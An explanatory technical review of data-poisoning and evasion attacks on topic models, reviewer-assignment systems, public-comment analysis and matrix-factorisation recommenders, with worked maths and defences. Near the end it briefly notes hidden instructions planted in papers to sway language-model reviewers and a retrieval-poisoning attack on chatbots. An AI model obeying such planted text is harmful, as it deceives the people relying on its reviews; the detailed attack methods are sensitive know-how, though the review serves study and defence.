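Mei and Zhu tested the attack on US congressional debates, newswire articles and New Year wishes. In one experiment, they brought "marijuana" into a topic's ten most probable words by adding the word about 350 times across 320 documents. The additions made up only 0.08% of the tokens in the collection, but the attacker had to be able to edit all 320 documents.

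Another attack demoted "Iraq". Demoting a word can require deleting it from other people's documents, which takes control of the stored text or of the process that collects it. Someone who posts comments or submits articles can only add words. If a word has a weight of 300 in a topic with a total weight of 10,000, and each deletion removes 0.9, lowering the word's probability from 0.03 to 0.01 takes about 220 deletions. An attacker who could only add text would have to raise other words above it, perhaps as many as ten.

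Single-word edits can leave strange sentences, and Mei and Zhu also tried attacks with stricter rules. One limited the edits by part of speech, and another edited whole sentences instead of individual words. Whole sentences can read naturally, but each contains other words that use up the budget and may shift the topics in ways the attacker doesn't want. The paper's text and a figure present the sentence attack as an experiment on the New Year wishes, but a table lists it under the congressional debates.

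The calculation took about 20 minutes, so computing time would not have deterred a serious attacker. The poisoned text also affected LDA fitted by Gibbs sampling, a common alternative to variational inference. A Gibbs sampler assigns each token to a random topic and then revises the assignments one at a time. The chance of choosing a topic depends on how common the topic is in the document and how common the word is in the topic. The same two quantities determine φ, which probably explains why an attack designed for variational inference also affects Gibbs sampling. An attacker may therefore not need to know which fitting method the victim uses.

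The comparison with random edits is weaker evidence for the value of the optimisation, because most documents in a varied collection are off-topic and adding a token to them does little. A better test would compare the method with a simple rule of adding the word to the documents in which the target topic is most prominent. Anyone with an ordinary topic model could follow this rule, and someone who knew the subject could approximate it by reading the documents. If it worked almost as well, the attack would need much less mathematics and inside knowledge than Mei and Zhu assumed.

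All three collections are old, and none shows how the method would work on a collection that keeps growing after the attack. New clean documents about the topic would raise its total weight and reduce the added words' share of it. In the earlier example, a word with a weight of 200 in a topic of 10,000 has a probability of 0.02. Doubling the topic's weight with clean text that doesn't use the word would halve that to 0.01.

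### Topics change without an attacker

LDA's topics vary between runs even without an attack, so an attack may fail on the victim's run, and an analyst may mistake an attack's effects for normal variation. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) found that changing only the order of the training data changed LDA's topics. With default settings, agreement between runs fell most sharply once the comparison included more than five words per topic. Published work usually lists ten words per topic, and such a list would rarely reappear intact in another run.

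Tenth place in a topic's word list is therefore a modest goal for an attack. A word that just makes the list in one run could drop out in the next, even with the same poisoned documents. To be more certain of success, the attacker would have to aim for a higher rank, which would use more of the budget. A convincing experiment would fit LDA to both the clean and the poisoned collection many times and compare how often the word appears in the list.

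Small changes to the text have a similar effect in a related model. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) removed words at random and refitted a structural topic model, an extension of LDA that can use facts about each document, such as its date or author. With one word removed, the two most distinctive words of the most prevalent topic were the same in all ten runs, but the third differed in some. With 100 removed, the runs had little or nothing in common.

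Random noise has to affect much more of the text than Mei and Zhu's edits did before it disrupts whole topics. In *Topic Stability over Noisy Sources* (2015), models with the right number of topics stayed highly stable only while the noise affected no more than 10% of the text, which is 125 times the 0.08% changed in the "marijuana" attack. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the stability score compares entire sets of topics and would barely change if one new word appeared near the bottom of one topic's list. The attack needs few edits partly because they are well chosen and partly because the intended change is small.

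LDA can put odd words in a topic even when nobody has tampered with the articles. When Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles, the 15 top words of the topic they named "Education" included "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy" (the last two are the names of Haitian leaders of the 1980s). An analyst used to such lists could easily overlook a planted word.

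How the analyst ranks the words also matters. Blei and Lafferty prefer a score that favours words that are more probable in one topic than in the others:

$$\text{score}_{kv} = p_{kv} \log \frac{p_{kv}}{\left(\prod_{j=1}^{K} p_{jv}\right)^{1/K}}.$$

A word with a probability of 0.03 in every topic scores zero. In a model with ten topics, a planted word with a probability of 0.02 in the target topic and 0.0001 in the other nine scores about 0.095. Ranking by this score filters out uninformative common words, but it can move the attacker's word further up the list.

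### Inspecting the documents behind a topic

Mei and Zhu suggested that a defender inspect the documents in which the target topic is prominent. This follows from how the attack works, since an added token has the most effect in those documents. They did not test the idea.

A defender would first need to know which topic to check. A suspicious word in a topic's top-ten list is a good lead, but an attack that removes a word leaves no such clue. The defender would then need to find about one extra token per document, spread over hundreds of documents. A speech that mentions marijuana once looks normal on its own. If trusted earlier copies of the documents exist, comparing against them would quickly expose the edits.

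The attacker could also adapt by editing documents that are less strongly on-topic. In the two-topic example, moving the edits from documents that are 90% about the topic to documents that are 60% about it raised the number of tokens needed only from about 200 to 210. A defender who read only the most strongly on-topic documents would miss all of these edits. Koh and colleagues class Mei and Zhu's work among attacks that stay within a budget but don't try to evade a defence. Their experiments on classifiers showed that an attack can become much stronger when the attacker plans for the filter, so an inspection rule that catches the original LDA attack might not catch a revised one.

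Another possible defence is differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen randomness to training to limit how much any single document can influence the result. Changing one document can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^c, where the defender chooses c. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) found that such learners resist poisoning when the attacker controls only a few training records, but that the protection weakens as the number grows.

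The LDA attack spreads its edits over many documents, which is difficult for this defence because the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^(kc) when k documents are poisoned. At a very strict setting of c = 0.01, five edited documents could raise the probability of the attacker's preferred outcome by only about 5%, but 320 could make it up to 25 times as likely. A real attack might achieve much less than these upper limits.

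Researchers have developed differentially private topic models to protect the people whose documents are in the collection, rather than to prevent poisoning. *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (Manzonelli, Zhang and Vadhan, 2024) showed that such protection may be necessary, because an attack on LDA can confidently identify documents from the training data. A defender who used one of these models against poisoning would have to accept some extra randomness in the topics, which are already unstable.

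## Where manipulated topic models could do harm

An attacker gains from changing a topic model's output only if someone acts on it. Conferences have used topic models to match submitted papers with reviewers, and researchers have shown in simulations that an author can manipulate the matching. Government agencies could use topic models to summarise public comments. Campaigners already fake millions of these comments, apparently without trying to influence any model.

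### Steering a paper to a chosen reviewer

Large conferences receive too many papers for an organiser to assign by hand. One widely used program, the Toronto Paper Matching System, uses LDA to describe both submissions and reviewers' past papers as mixtures of topics. Autobid, an open-source version, scores each pairing of submission and reviewer by multiplying their shares of each topic and adding the results. Suppose one reviewer's work is 70% cryptography and 30% networks, and another's is 20% and 80%. A submission that is 60% cryptography and 40% networks scores 0.54 with the first reviewer and 0.44 with the second. If the author edits it until LDA classes it as 30% cryptography and 70% networks, the scores become 0.42 and 0.62, and the second reviewer becomes the better match.

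Attacks of this kind are evasion, not poisoning, because the model's own topics stay the same.

*EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first evasion attack on LDA. The attacker replaces a small share of a document's words with similar ones to move a chosen topic up or down in that document's mixture. Zhou and colleagues proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, even for an attacker who can look up the exact effect of any set. Replacements can interact, so the best set may not be made up of the best individual replacements. There are more than 10^76 ways to choose 32 words from a 3,211-word paper, the average length in one experiment.

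EvaLDA gets around this with two simplifications. The first replaces the slow Gibbs sampling, which took 500 rounds per document in the experiments, with a formula for topic k's share of the document:

$$\theta_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_v n_v\, p_{kv}\right)^t.$$

N is the document's length, t is the number of simulated rounds, and the part in brackets is the average probability of the document's words in topic k. The second simplification treats each swap as independent. The algorithm finds the best permitted replacement for every word, ranks the swaps and makes them in order until the budget runs out. Raising the average to a power doesn't change which swap increases it most, so the method in effect chooses the swaps that most increase a word's probability in the target topic. This is probably why t made little difference to the results.

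In 50 machine-learning papers, replacing 1% of the words moved a topic from tenth place to about seventh on average and raised its share of the document by 1.7 percentage points. In short news articles, replacing 2% of the words moved the topic up by less than one place. When the attacker could use only dictionary synonyms, the gain on the machine-learning papers fell from 2.6 places to about 0.5. Most of the effect therefore came from words that appear in similar contexts but aren't synonyms, and swapping these in can change what a text says. In the paper's example, two swaps in a 111-word article about a murder trial moved a topic from tenth to fourth, but they also turned a witness's "testimony" into a "conviction" and the judge into a "prosecutor".

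The attack is white-box, since it needs the model's word probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether it would change who reviewed a paper. Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of an attack on reviewer assignment in *No more Reviewer #2*, simulating Autobid's assignments for a security conference with 165 reviewers and using 32 of its accepted papers. Reviewers in the same field share many topics, so adding words that suit one reviewer also tends to promote that person's close colleagues. Their attack therefore looks for words typical of the target reviewer but not of other reviewers near the same rank. It then edits the paper, checks the new ranking and repeats, because adding a reference or a sentence always brings in other words.

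An author with full knowledge of the reviewer-assignment system succeeded in 99.7% of attacks. The targets were fairly easy, because the system assigned the top five reviewers to each paper and the reviewers the author wanted already ranked between sixth and tenth. Even so, adding one reviewer typically took 704 changes to the paper's word counts, about 9% of an average paper, and removing one took 1,032.

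Most of those changes were invisible to a human reader. An attacker can put hidden text in a PDF for the assignment software to extract, or swap letters for lookalike characters so that the software no longer recognises a word. When the attacker could make only visible changes (up to 30 extra references, 25 synonyms, 20 spelling mistakes and a little machine-written text), the success rate fell to 41%. This test included only targets that needed no more than 1,000 changes.

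The black-box version also depends on hidden text. The attacker knows who is on the committee, collects their published papers and trains surrogate models on them. Because LDA's results vary between runs, Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked eight surrogates at once. They succeeded in up to 90% of attempts to select a reviewer and 81% of attempts to reject one. The attacks needed a median of 7,556 changes, almost as many as there are words in an average paper, which is too many to make visibly without ruining the paper.

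Conferences can block the hidden text by reading each page as an image, the way a person sees it. This stopped the invisible attacks completely but had no effect on the visible ones. It took 56 seconds per paper instead of 0.14, so 10,000 submissions would need about 156 hours of computing, which organisers can divide among several machines.

Readers are a weaker safeguard. In a small study, security researchers reviewed 12 manipulated papers (with no hidden text) and nine originals. They flagged one manipulated paper and two originals as suspicious.

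### Matching by meaning instead of topics

Many machine-learning conferences have since moved from LDA to SPECTER, a neural network that turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is close to the lists for similar papers. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) studies how an author and a reviewer can exploit SPECTER together to get the author's submission assigned to that reviewer. The reviewer deletes all but one paper from their profile, keeping the one closest to the submission. The author then adds some background on that paper's theme to the abstract, along with up to ten of its keywords. The keywords work even when used in a different sense, as when the mathematical term "manifold" was added to an abstract in the phrase "increased manifold".

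The pair needs SPECTER's weights, which are public, and can use the previous year's reviewer list to predict whether the attack will succeed. Hsieh and colleagues tested the attack on a conference with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers. In 25 attacks with human editing, a reviewer who started 101st for a paper reached the top five 92% of the time. A fully automatic version succeeded in 93% of 300 attempts, and in 67% when the reviewer started 1,001st. Trimming the profile without changing the abstract was enough in 41% of cases. These colluders started much further down the ranking than Eisenhofer and colleagues' targets and made far fewer edits, so the newer system looks easier to manipulate than LDA.

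Requiring reviewers to keep more papers in their profiles made the attack less effective. The conference platform has since added safeguards based on the findings, and a major conference has used them.

Both studies were simulations, but some authors do cheat in similar ways. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that scientists have put invisible instructions in papers to get good reviews from language models.

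To poison a reviewer-assignment system, an attacker would have to change the papers its topic model is trained on. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' simulation, the model was trained on 20 papers by each of 165 reviewers. A dishonest reviewer who could choose which 20 to supply would control 0.6% of the collection. Mei and Zhu changed a smaller share, 0.08% of tokens, but they spread their edits over 320 documents, and nobody has shown that 20 would be enough.

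Research assessment offers a similar opportunity for manipulation because applicants write the documents being modelled. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018), in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, refitted LDA to 6,638 descriptions of research impact from a national assessment in Britain. Removing a small fraction of the descriptions changed LDA's results much more than those of an older statistical method. They advised against interpreting the topics on their own in decisions such as grant selection. The experiment did not simulate an attack, so it shows that the model is sensitive to its data but not that an applicant could benefit from manipulating it.

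### Fake comments in public consultations

If an agency fits a topic model to the comments it receives, every comment is training data. Anyone who can submit a comment can therefore poison the model without editing other people's text.

The best-documented flood of fake comments came in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by the New York Attorney General, published in 2021, found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. The firms it hired attached the names of real people to comments without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old student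 used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

Neither account describes anyone tuning the text against a topic model. The industry campaign wanted to make support for repeal look widespread, which required only a large number of comments. Until September 2026, a sender could inflate the count on the US government's comment website without writing the extra comments. The form let the sender state how many people a comment represented, up to 999,999, and added that figure to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this and saw one count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*).

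More recent campaigns have also sought large numbers of comments. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, Canary Media reported. An investigation carried by Government Technology traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The regulator contacted about 175 of the people listed as senders, according to Planning Magazine, and three of the five who replied said they had sent nothing. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the regulator did not definitively conclude that AI wrote them.

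Britain's health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as coming from bots. All 90,835 contained only multiple-choice answers, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports, so a topic model would have had no text from them to analyse.

### What copied text does to LDA

Comments can distort topics even if the sender knows nothing about LDA. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, duplicated articles in news collections and refitted the model each time. When they repeated a single article in a collection of 2,500, LDA modelled the other articles about as well as before until there were 4,096 copies, more than all the other articles combined. The copies mostly ended up in one or a few topics, which an analyst could recognise and ignore.

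Copying many different articles did more damage because words from the copies spread into more topics' word lists. One form letter sent 10,000 times should therefore be easier to set aside than 20 different letters sent 500 times each, which could take up most of the topics in a small model. At the FCC, fake comments outnumbered genuine ones by about four to one, so copied text could well have overwhelmed a topic model of the comments, though how badly would depend on how much the wording varied.

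An analyst can remove near-copies before fitting a topic model. Schofield and colleagues cleaned their collections by deleting articles that shared more than 70% of their words with a longer one. But their experiments covered only exact copies and fixed passages. A language model can now write thousands of comments that make the same point in different words, and a filter based on shared words might miss them.

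A deliberate attack might need surprisingly few comments. Take the earlier example of a topic with a total weight of 10,000, in which the attacker wants to raise a word's weight from 5 to a probability of 0.02. Suppose each fake comment has 50 words that the model counts, and 0.9 of each goes to the topic. If every comment uses the planted word twice, n comments give it a probability of

$$\frac{5 + 1.8n}{10{,}000 + 45n},$$

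which reaches 0.02 at about 217 comments. With three uses per comment, 109 are enough. With only one use, no number of comments would do it, because the other 49 words enlarge the topic too quickly. The calculation holds the model's assignments fixed, and a topic five times as large would need five times as many comments. Still, either total is tiny beside the campaigns above.

It is less clear what the attacker would gain. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and the emphasis is on the substance of distinct arguments. Making a theme look popular might therefore achieve little with an agency that follows the law closely. Burying an opponent's argument could matter more if officials used the topics to decide which comments to read. A technical objection that appears in only a dozen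 comments may never get its own topic, and flooding the collection with other comments reduces its chances further.

### Newer topic models

Many analysts now use topic models built on neural networks. BERTopic, a popular example, turns each document into an embedding, groups nearby documents into clusters and lists the words that are unusually common in each cluster. Other tools use a language model to read the documents and describe each topic. There seems to be little or no published work from 2025 or 2026 on poisoning these systems. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes a "topic-level" attack on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, not on a topic model. The attacker chooses a subject and plants documents that the chatbot will retrieve for many different questions about it.

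Mei and Zhu's derivation doesn't carry over to topic models that use embeddings. It treats a document as a list of word counts, which the attacker can raise by a fraction and round later. An embedding also depends on word order and context, and a sentence with 0.4 of an extra word has no embedding. Hsieh and colleagues found that a keyword's effect could depend on where in the abstract they put it.

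The derivation also needs equations that the fitted model satisfies and that change smoothly with the data. BERTopic normally uses a pretrained embedding network, so the collection doesn't affect the network's parameters. The clustering step does depend on the collection, but a document either joins a cluster or doesn't, so small changes usually have no effect until one more moves the whole document. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Some neural topic models do train on the collection by gradient descent, and an attacker could in principle differentiate through that training, as described earlier for classifiers.

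Finally, LDA gives every word in a fixed vocabulary a weight in each topic, so an attacker can set a target weight for each one. A language model can describe a topic in words that appear in none of the documents, so the attacker would need another way to measure success.

These obstacles rule out the calculation, but the attack is still possible because BERTopic's word lists come from counting words within each cluster. Adding a word to documents in the right cluster moves it up the list, and each copy counts in full as long as the document stays in that cluster. A tool that uses a language model to read the documents might be vulnerable to an even simpler method, the hidden instructions that authors have already tried on AI reviewers.

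## Fake ratings against matrix factorisation

Anyone who can open accounts on a site can add rows to its recommender's training data. The attacker must choose which items the fake users rate, and how highly. Li and colleagues showed how to calculate both for two standard matrix factorisation methods, assuming a white-box attacker.

### Completing a mostly empty table

The Netflix competition was a public contest to predict film ratings. Its user-by-item matrix had about 400,000 rows and 20,000 columns, with about 1% of the cells filled (Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2014, *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*). If tastes were arbitrary, nobody could predict the other 99%. Matrix factorisation assumes that a small number of factors explain most ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, put the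 typical number at 20 to 100. The first factor in their model of the Netflix data separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads, although nobody had given the model those categories.

With 50 factors, 420,000 vectors (21 million numbers) represent 8 billion cells. A matrix built this way from vectors of length k has rank at most k, so the method finds a low-rank matrix that fits the known ratings.

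Let r_ij be user i's rating of item j, and let u_i and v_j be their vectors. Training minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{known}} \left(r_{ij} - u_i^\top v_j\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|v_j\|^2\right).$$

The second part is a ridge penalty, which keeps the vectors short. (Li and colleagues print it with an extra factor of 2, but their later equations fit the version here.)

This problem isn't convex, because it multiplies unknown user vectors by unknown item vectors. Alternating minimisation therefore holds the item vectors fixed while it finds the best user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed while it finds the best item vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Each step is a set of separate ridge regressions, one per user or item. *Low-rank Matrix Completion using Alternating Minimization* (Jain, Netrapalli and Sanghavi, 2012) notes that the method was a major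 component of the winning Netflix entry.

Nuclear-norm minimisation works on the completed matrix X instead. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of user numbers by a row of item numbers. Every pattern has a strength, called a singular value, and the rank is the number of patterns whose strength isn't zero. Searching directly for the matrix of lowest rank is hopeless at this scale, because every known exact algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the size of the matrix (*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) explains the problem). The usual substitute is to penalise the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm:

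$$\min_X \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{known}} \left(r_{ij} - x_{ij}\right)^2 + 2\lambda \|X\|_*.$$

This version is convex. One algorithm fills the blanks with its current guesses, computes the singular values, subtracts λ from each, sets any negative results to zero, and repeats. If λ is 1, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0, so the third pattern disappears and the rank falls to two.

Hastie and colleagues relate the two methods using the fact that a matrix's nuclear norm is the smallest possible value of half the summed squared lengths of the vectors that produce it. The two penalties above therefore match. If the vectors have enough entries, the two problems also have the same best answer, although alternating minimisation may stop before reaching it.

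### What the attacker maximises

Li and colleagues consider three objectives for an attacker whose budget limits the number of fake users, the items each may rate and the size of each rating. The recommender's predictions are denoted r̄ before the attack and r̂ after it.

An availability attack tries to change as many predictions as possible, by as much as possible:

$$A_{\text{av}} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{unknown}} \left(\hat r_{ij} - \bar r_{ij}\right)^2.$$

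This formula measures disturbance rather than error. A change that happened to make a prediction more accurate would also count as a success.

An integrity attack tries to move a chosen set of items J, with a weight w for each:

$$A_{\text{in}} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in J} w_j\, \hat r_{ij}.$$

Positive weights promote an item and negative weights demote it.

A hybrid attack combines the two:

$$A = \mu_1 A_{\text{av}} + \mu_2 A_{\text{in}}.$$

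An attacker sets μ₁ to 1 and μ₂ to −1 to disrupt the whole system while pushing one film down. Setting μ₁ to −1 penalises other disturbances, which Li and colleagues call a "light trace".

### How one fake rating moves an item

The optimality conditions show how the item vectors depend on the fake ratings. Let fake user f have vector ũ_f and give item j the rating r̃_fj. At the optimum, the slope of the training loss with respect to v_j is zero, so

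$$\lambda v_j = \sum_i \left(r_{ij} - u_i^\top v_j\right)u_i + \sum_f \left(\tilde r_{fj} - \tilde u_f^\top v_j\right)\tilde u_f,$$

where the sums cover only the users who rated the item. Collecting the terms in v_j gives

$$\left(\lambda I + S_j\right) v_j = \sum_i r_{ij} u_i + \sum_f \tilde r_{fj}\tilde u_f, \qquad S_j = \sum_i u_i u_i^\top + \sum_f \tilde u_f \tilde u_f^\top.$$

If the user vectors stay fixed, differentiating is easy:

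$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde r_{fj}} = \left(\lambda I + S_j\right)^{-1}\tilde u_f.$$

S_j grows with every user who rates item j, so a fake rating changes a popular item's vector less. Multiplying that change by a real user's vector gives the change in that user's predicted rating.

Suppose each user and item vector is a single number. Three real users, each with a factor of 1, rate an item −1, and the penalty λ is 1. The item's factor is −3 / (1 + 3) = −0.75, which is also the prediction for each real user. A fake user with a factor of 1 then rates the item +2, which raises the item's factor and each prediction to (−3 + 2) / (1 + 4) = −0.2. The derivative with respect to the fake rating is 1/5, so a rating of +1 would have given −0.4.

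If 300 real users had rated the item −1, the same fake rating would have moved its factor only from about −0.997 to −0.987.

The fake user's own factor also makes a difference:

| Fake user's factor | Item's factor after a rating of +2 |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.125 |

In the first row, a high rating from the fake user lowers the item's predicted rating. The model has placed the fake user at the opposite end of the scale from the real users, so it predicts that they will dislike what the fake user likes. This attacker would do better to rate the item −2, which gives −0.2. An attacker following the gradient would choose that rating, but one relying on intuition would probably get it wrong.

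Many real systems are easier to manipulate than this one because they include a separate term, recommended by Koren and colleagues, for how far each item's ratings sit above or below the overall average. A high fake rating raises that term, and with it the item's predicted rating for every user, whatever tastes the model attributes to the fake user.

### Which effects the gradient leaves out

The fake user's factor comes from the ratings that this user gives to other items, often called filler items. In the example, when the fake user's factor is 1, a small increase in it changes the item's factor at a rate of 0.48, more than twice the effect of raising the rating itself. But the formula above holds user vectors fixed, so in an integrity attack it gives every filler rating a gradient of zero and doesn't show the attacker how to fill out the profile.

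Li and colleagues calculate how a fake user's vector responds to that user's ratings. But this result does not enter the attacker's objective, because the objective covers only predictions for real users, which depend on the real users' vectors and the item vectors.

The derivation also treats real users' vectors as fixed because their ratings don't change, but each user's vector depends on the vectors of the items that user has rated, and the attack changes those. Suppose each real user in the example also gave a rating of about 1.81 to a second item with a factor of 1. Before the attack, the best factor for each user is (1.81 + 0.75) / (1 + 1 + 0.56) = 1. After the attack, it is (1.81 + 0.2) / (1 + 1 + 0.04), or about 0.99. This small shift alters the user's predictions for every item, and the item vectors then shift again in response.

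*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the same simplification. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) shows that more exact gradients can produce stronger attacks. The simplification doesn't invalidate Li and colleagues' measurements of damage, because their attacker retrains the recommender after every step, but a better search might have found more damaging attacks.

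Choosing the best items for each fake user to rate is a hard combinatorial problem, so the projected gradient version of the attack picks the items at random and optimises only the ratings.

### Corners in the nuclear norm

The nuclear norm has sharp corners, which rule out ordinary differentiation. For example, with a single number x, minimising (r − x)² + 2λ|x| gives x = r − λ when r is above λ, and x = 0 when r lies between −λ and λ. If λ is 1, raising r from 3 to 3.1 raises x from 2 to 2.1, but raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves x at 0. Similarly, a pattern in the fake ratings that is too weak to raise a singular value above zero does not appear in the completed matrix.

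At the corner, |x| has no single slope. Any number s between −1 and 1 will serve, and the optimality condition becomes r − x = λs for some such s. For matrices, the corresponding condition on each known rating is

$$r_{ij} = u_i^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)v_j + \lambda w_{ij}.$$

Here Σ contains the nonzero singular values, u_i and v_j come from the corresponding singular vectors, and w_ij makes up the remaining difference, as s did.

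Li and colleagues treat the slack as fixed and solve these equations for one user's or one item's vector at a time. The equations may have no exact solution if they outnumber the unknowns, or many if there are fewer, so they add a small ridge penalty that guarantees exactly one solution. They then differentiate this solution much as before, again assuming that real users' vectors don't respond.

One formula in their appendix appears to be wrong. It gives the rate at which a singular value changes with a rating as 1/(ab), where a and b are the user's and the item's entries in the pattern. For a completely filled matrix, the standard result is ab. For example, a two-by-two matrix in which every cell is 2 has one nonzero singular value, 4, and a and b are both 1/√2. Raising one cell by 0.1 raises the singular value to about 4.05, a rate of about 1/2, which matches the standard result. The appendix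 formula gives 2. Its sign is right, but it overstates the effect most for ratings that have little influence on the singular value, so the nuclear-norm attack may be weaker than it could be.

### Making fake users look real

Real users don't pick films at random, so a fake user who does may stand out. Li and colleagues' second method makes fake users imitate real ones by treating the choice of fake ratings as a problem in Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with evidence.

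The prior describes normal behaviour. For each item, it is a normal distribution with the mean ξ_j and variance σ_j² of the real ratings. In place of evidence, the method uses the attacker's objective, so that fake ratings count as more "likely" the more they help the attacker. Multiplying the two gives

$$p(\tilde r) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{f,j}\frac{(\tilde r_{fj} - \xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \beta A\right).$$

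The constant β sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose an item's ratings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and each extra point on the fake rating adds 1 to A. The most probable fake rating is then 0.5 + β. If β is 0.6, this is 1.1, which looks like an ordinary favourable opinion. If β is 3, it is 3.5, which is above the maximum permitted rating, so the attacker has to reduce it to that maximum.

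Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible because A depends on retraining the recommender. The attacker draws samples from it instead, using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that adding the right amount of random noise to gradient steps, while gradually shrinking the steps, turns an optimiser into a sampler. Each update with step size s is

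$$\tilde r_{fj} \leftarrow \tilde r_{fj} + \frac{s}{2}\left(-\frac{\tilde r_{fj} - \xi_j}{\sigma_j^2} + \beta\frac{\partial A}{\partial \tilde r_{fj}}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is normal noise with variance s. The first term in the brackets pulls the rating back towards the item's average, and the second pushes it in the direction that helps the attacker.

The sampler gives each fake user a rating for every item, far more than the budget allows. The attacker keeps the ratings that are largest in absolute value and trims them to the permitted range. This step probably undoes some of the disguise, because the largest few of thousands of random draws will mostly be extreme, so a typical fake user would rate nearly every item in the profile very high or very low.

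The prior also treats items as independent. Real people who enjoy one horror film tend to enjoy others, but the prior doesn't make fake users consistent in this way. Li and colleagues suggest that defenders look for unusual correlations.

### Results on MovieLens

The experiments used MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. Li and colleagues shifted the ratings to run from −2 to 2 and kept only users who had rated at least 20 films. They compared projected gradient ascent, the imitation method and a "uniform" attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random films. Nuclear-norm minimisation requires more computation, so they tested it on a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films.

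In the availability attack on alternating minimisation, projected gradient ascent changed the predictions most, the imitation method slightly less, and the uniform attack least. The results for nuclear-norm minimisation were similar, but the two training problems are closely related, so this adds less support than similar results on a different kind of recommender would.

The paper reports most effect sizes only in charts, which one reviewer for NIPS 2016, where it was published, called "very small and hard to read". Another reviewer saw little difference between the optimised attacks and the uniform one until fake profiles reached 10% or even 15%. On the full MovieLens dataset, 10% would mean 13,800 fake accounts, and an attacker with that many could cause nearly as much disruption without optimising the fake ratings.

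The integrity attacks targeted one film, chosen at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. When the attacker wanted only to demote the film, its average prediction fell to about −0.3, equivalent to a drop from 3.8 to 2.7 on a scale of one to five stars. With the light-trace setting, the average fell to about −0.1. Li and colleagues don't state in words how many fake users these results required.

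The light-trace attacker lost only about a fifth of the effect, and part of that loss may be unrelated to protecting other films, because the penalty for disturbance, as written, also covers the target film. With a weight of 2 on the target, moving a user's prediction by δ adds 2δ to the attacker's objective and subtracts δ². The best shift is therefore exactly one point, and the reported shift was 0.9.

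The uniform attack is a poor comparison for a targeted attack. If each fake user rates 25 random films out of 27,000, fewer than one in a thousand will rate the target. The NIPS reviewer who called it a strawman suggested a baseline that favours the target film. Under a simple rule, every fake user would give the target the lowest permitted rating and choose its other ratings at random. The approximate gradient ignores filler ratings, so the optimised attack may not differ much from that rule. The paper doesn't show how much the optimisation adds.

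Several reviewers also objected that real attackers rarely know all the ratings or the exact algorithm. This problem has grown as new kinds of recommender have appeared. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) notes that these newer recommenders are a challenge for attacks designed around one fixed surrogate model.

Wang and Xu (2012) had proved earlier, in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, that factorisation withstands fake users who behave honestly except on a few target items. But their proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution, and it limits only the average error over the whole matrix, which can be tiny even when predictions for one film are badly wrong. If every prediction for one film out of 27,000 is off by 1.1 points and all other predictions are perfect, the root-mean-square error is less than 0.007.

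Wang and Xu's guarantee holds against fake users who rate many items dishonestly only if the number of fake users stays below a limit that grows with the square root of the number of honest users. With 138,000 honest users and ten factors, the limit is at most 37. Larger attacks may still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Passing a t-test

Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the items that fake users rated with those that normal users rated. This test checks whether the average difference between paired values is larger than chance would explain. For projected gradient ascent, the p-value was below 0.05, the usual threshold for declaring a difference. For the imitation method with β set to 0.6, it was about 0.7, and they described those profiles as hard to distinguish from normal ones.

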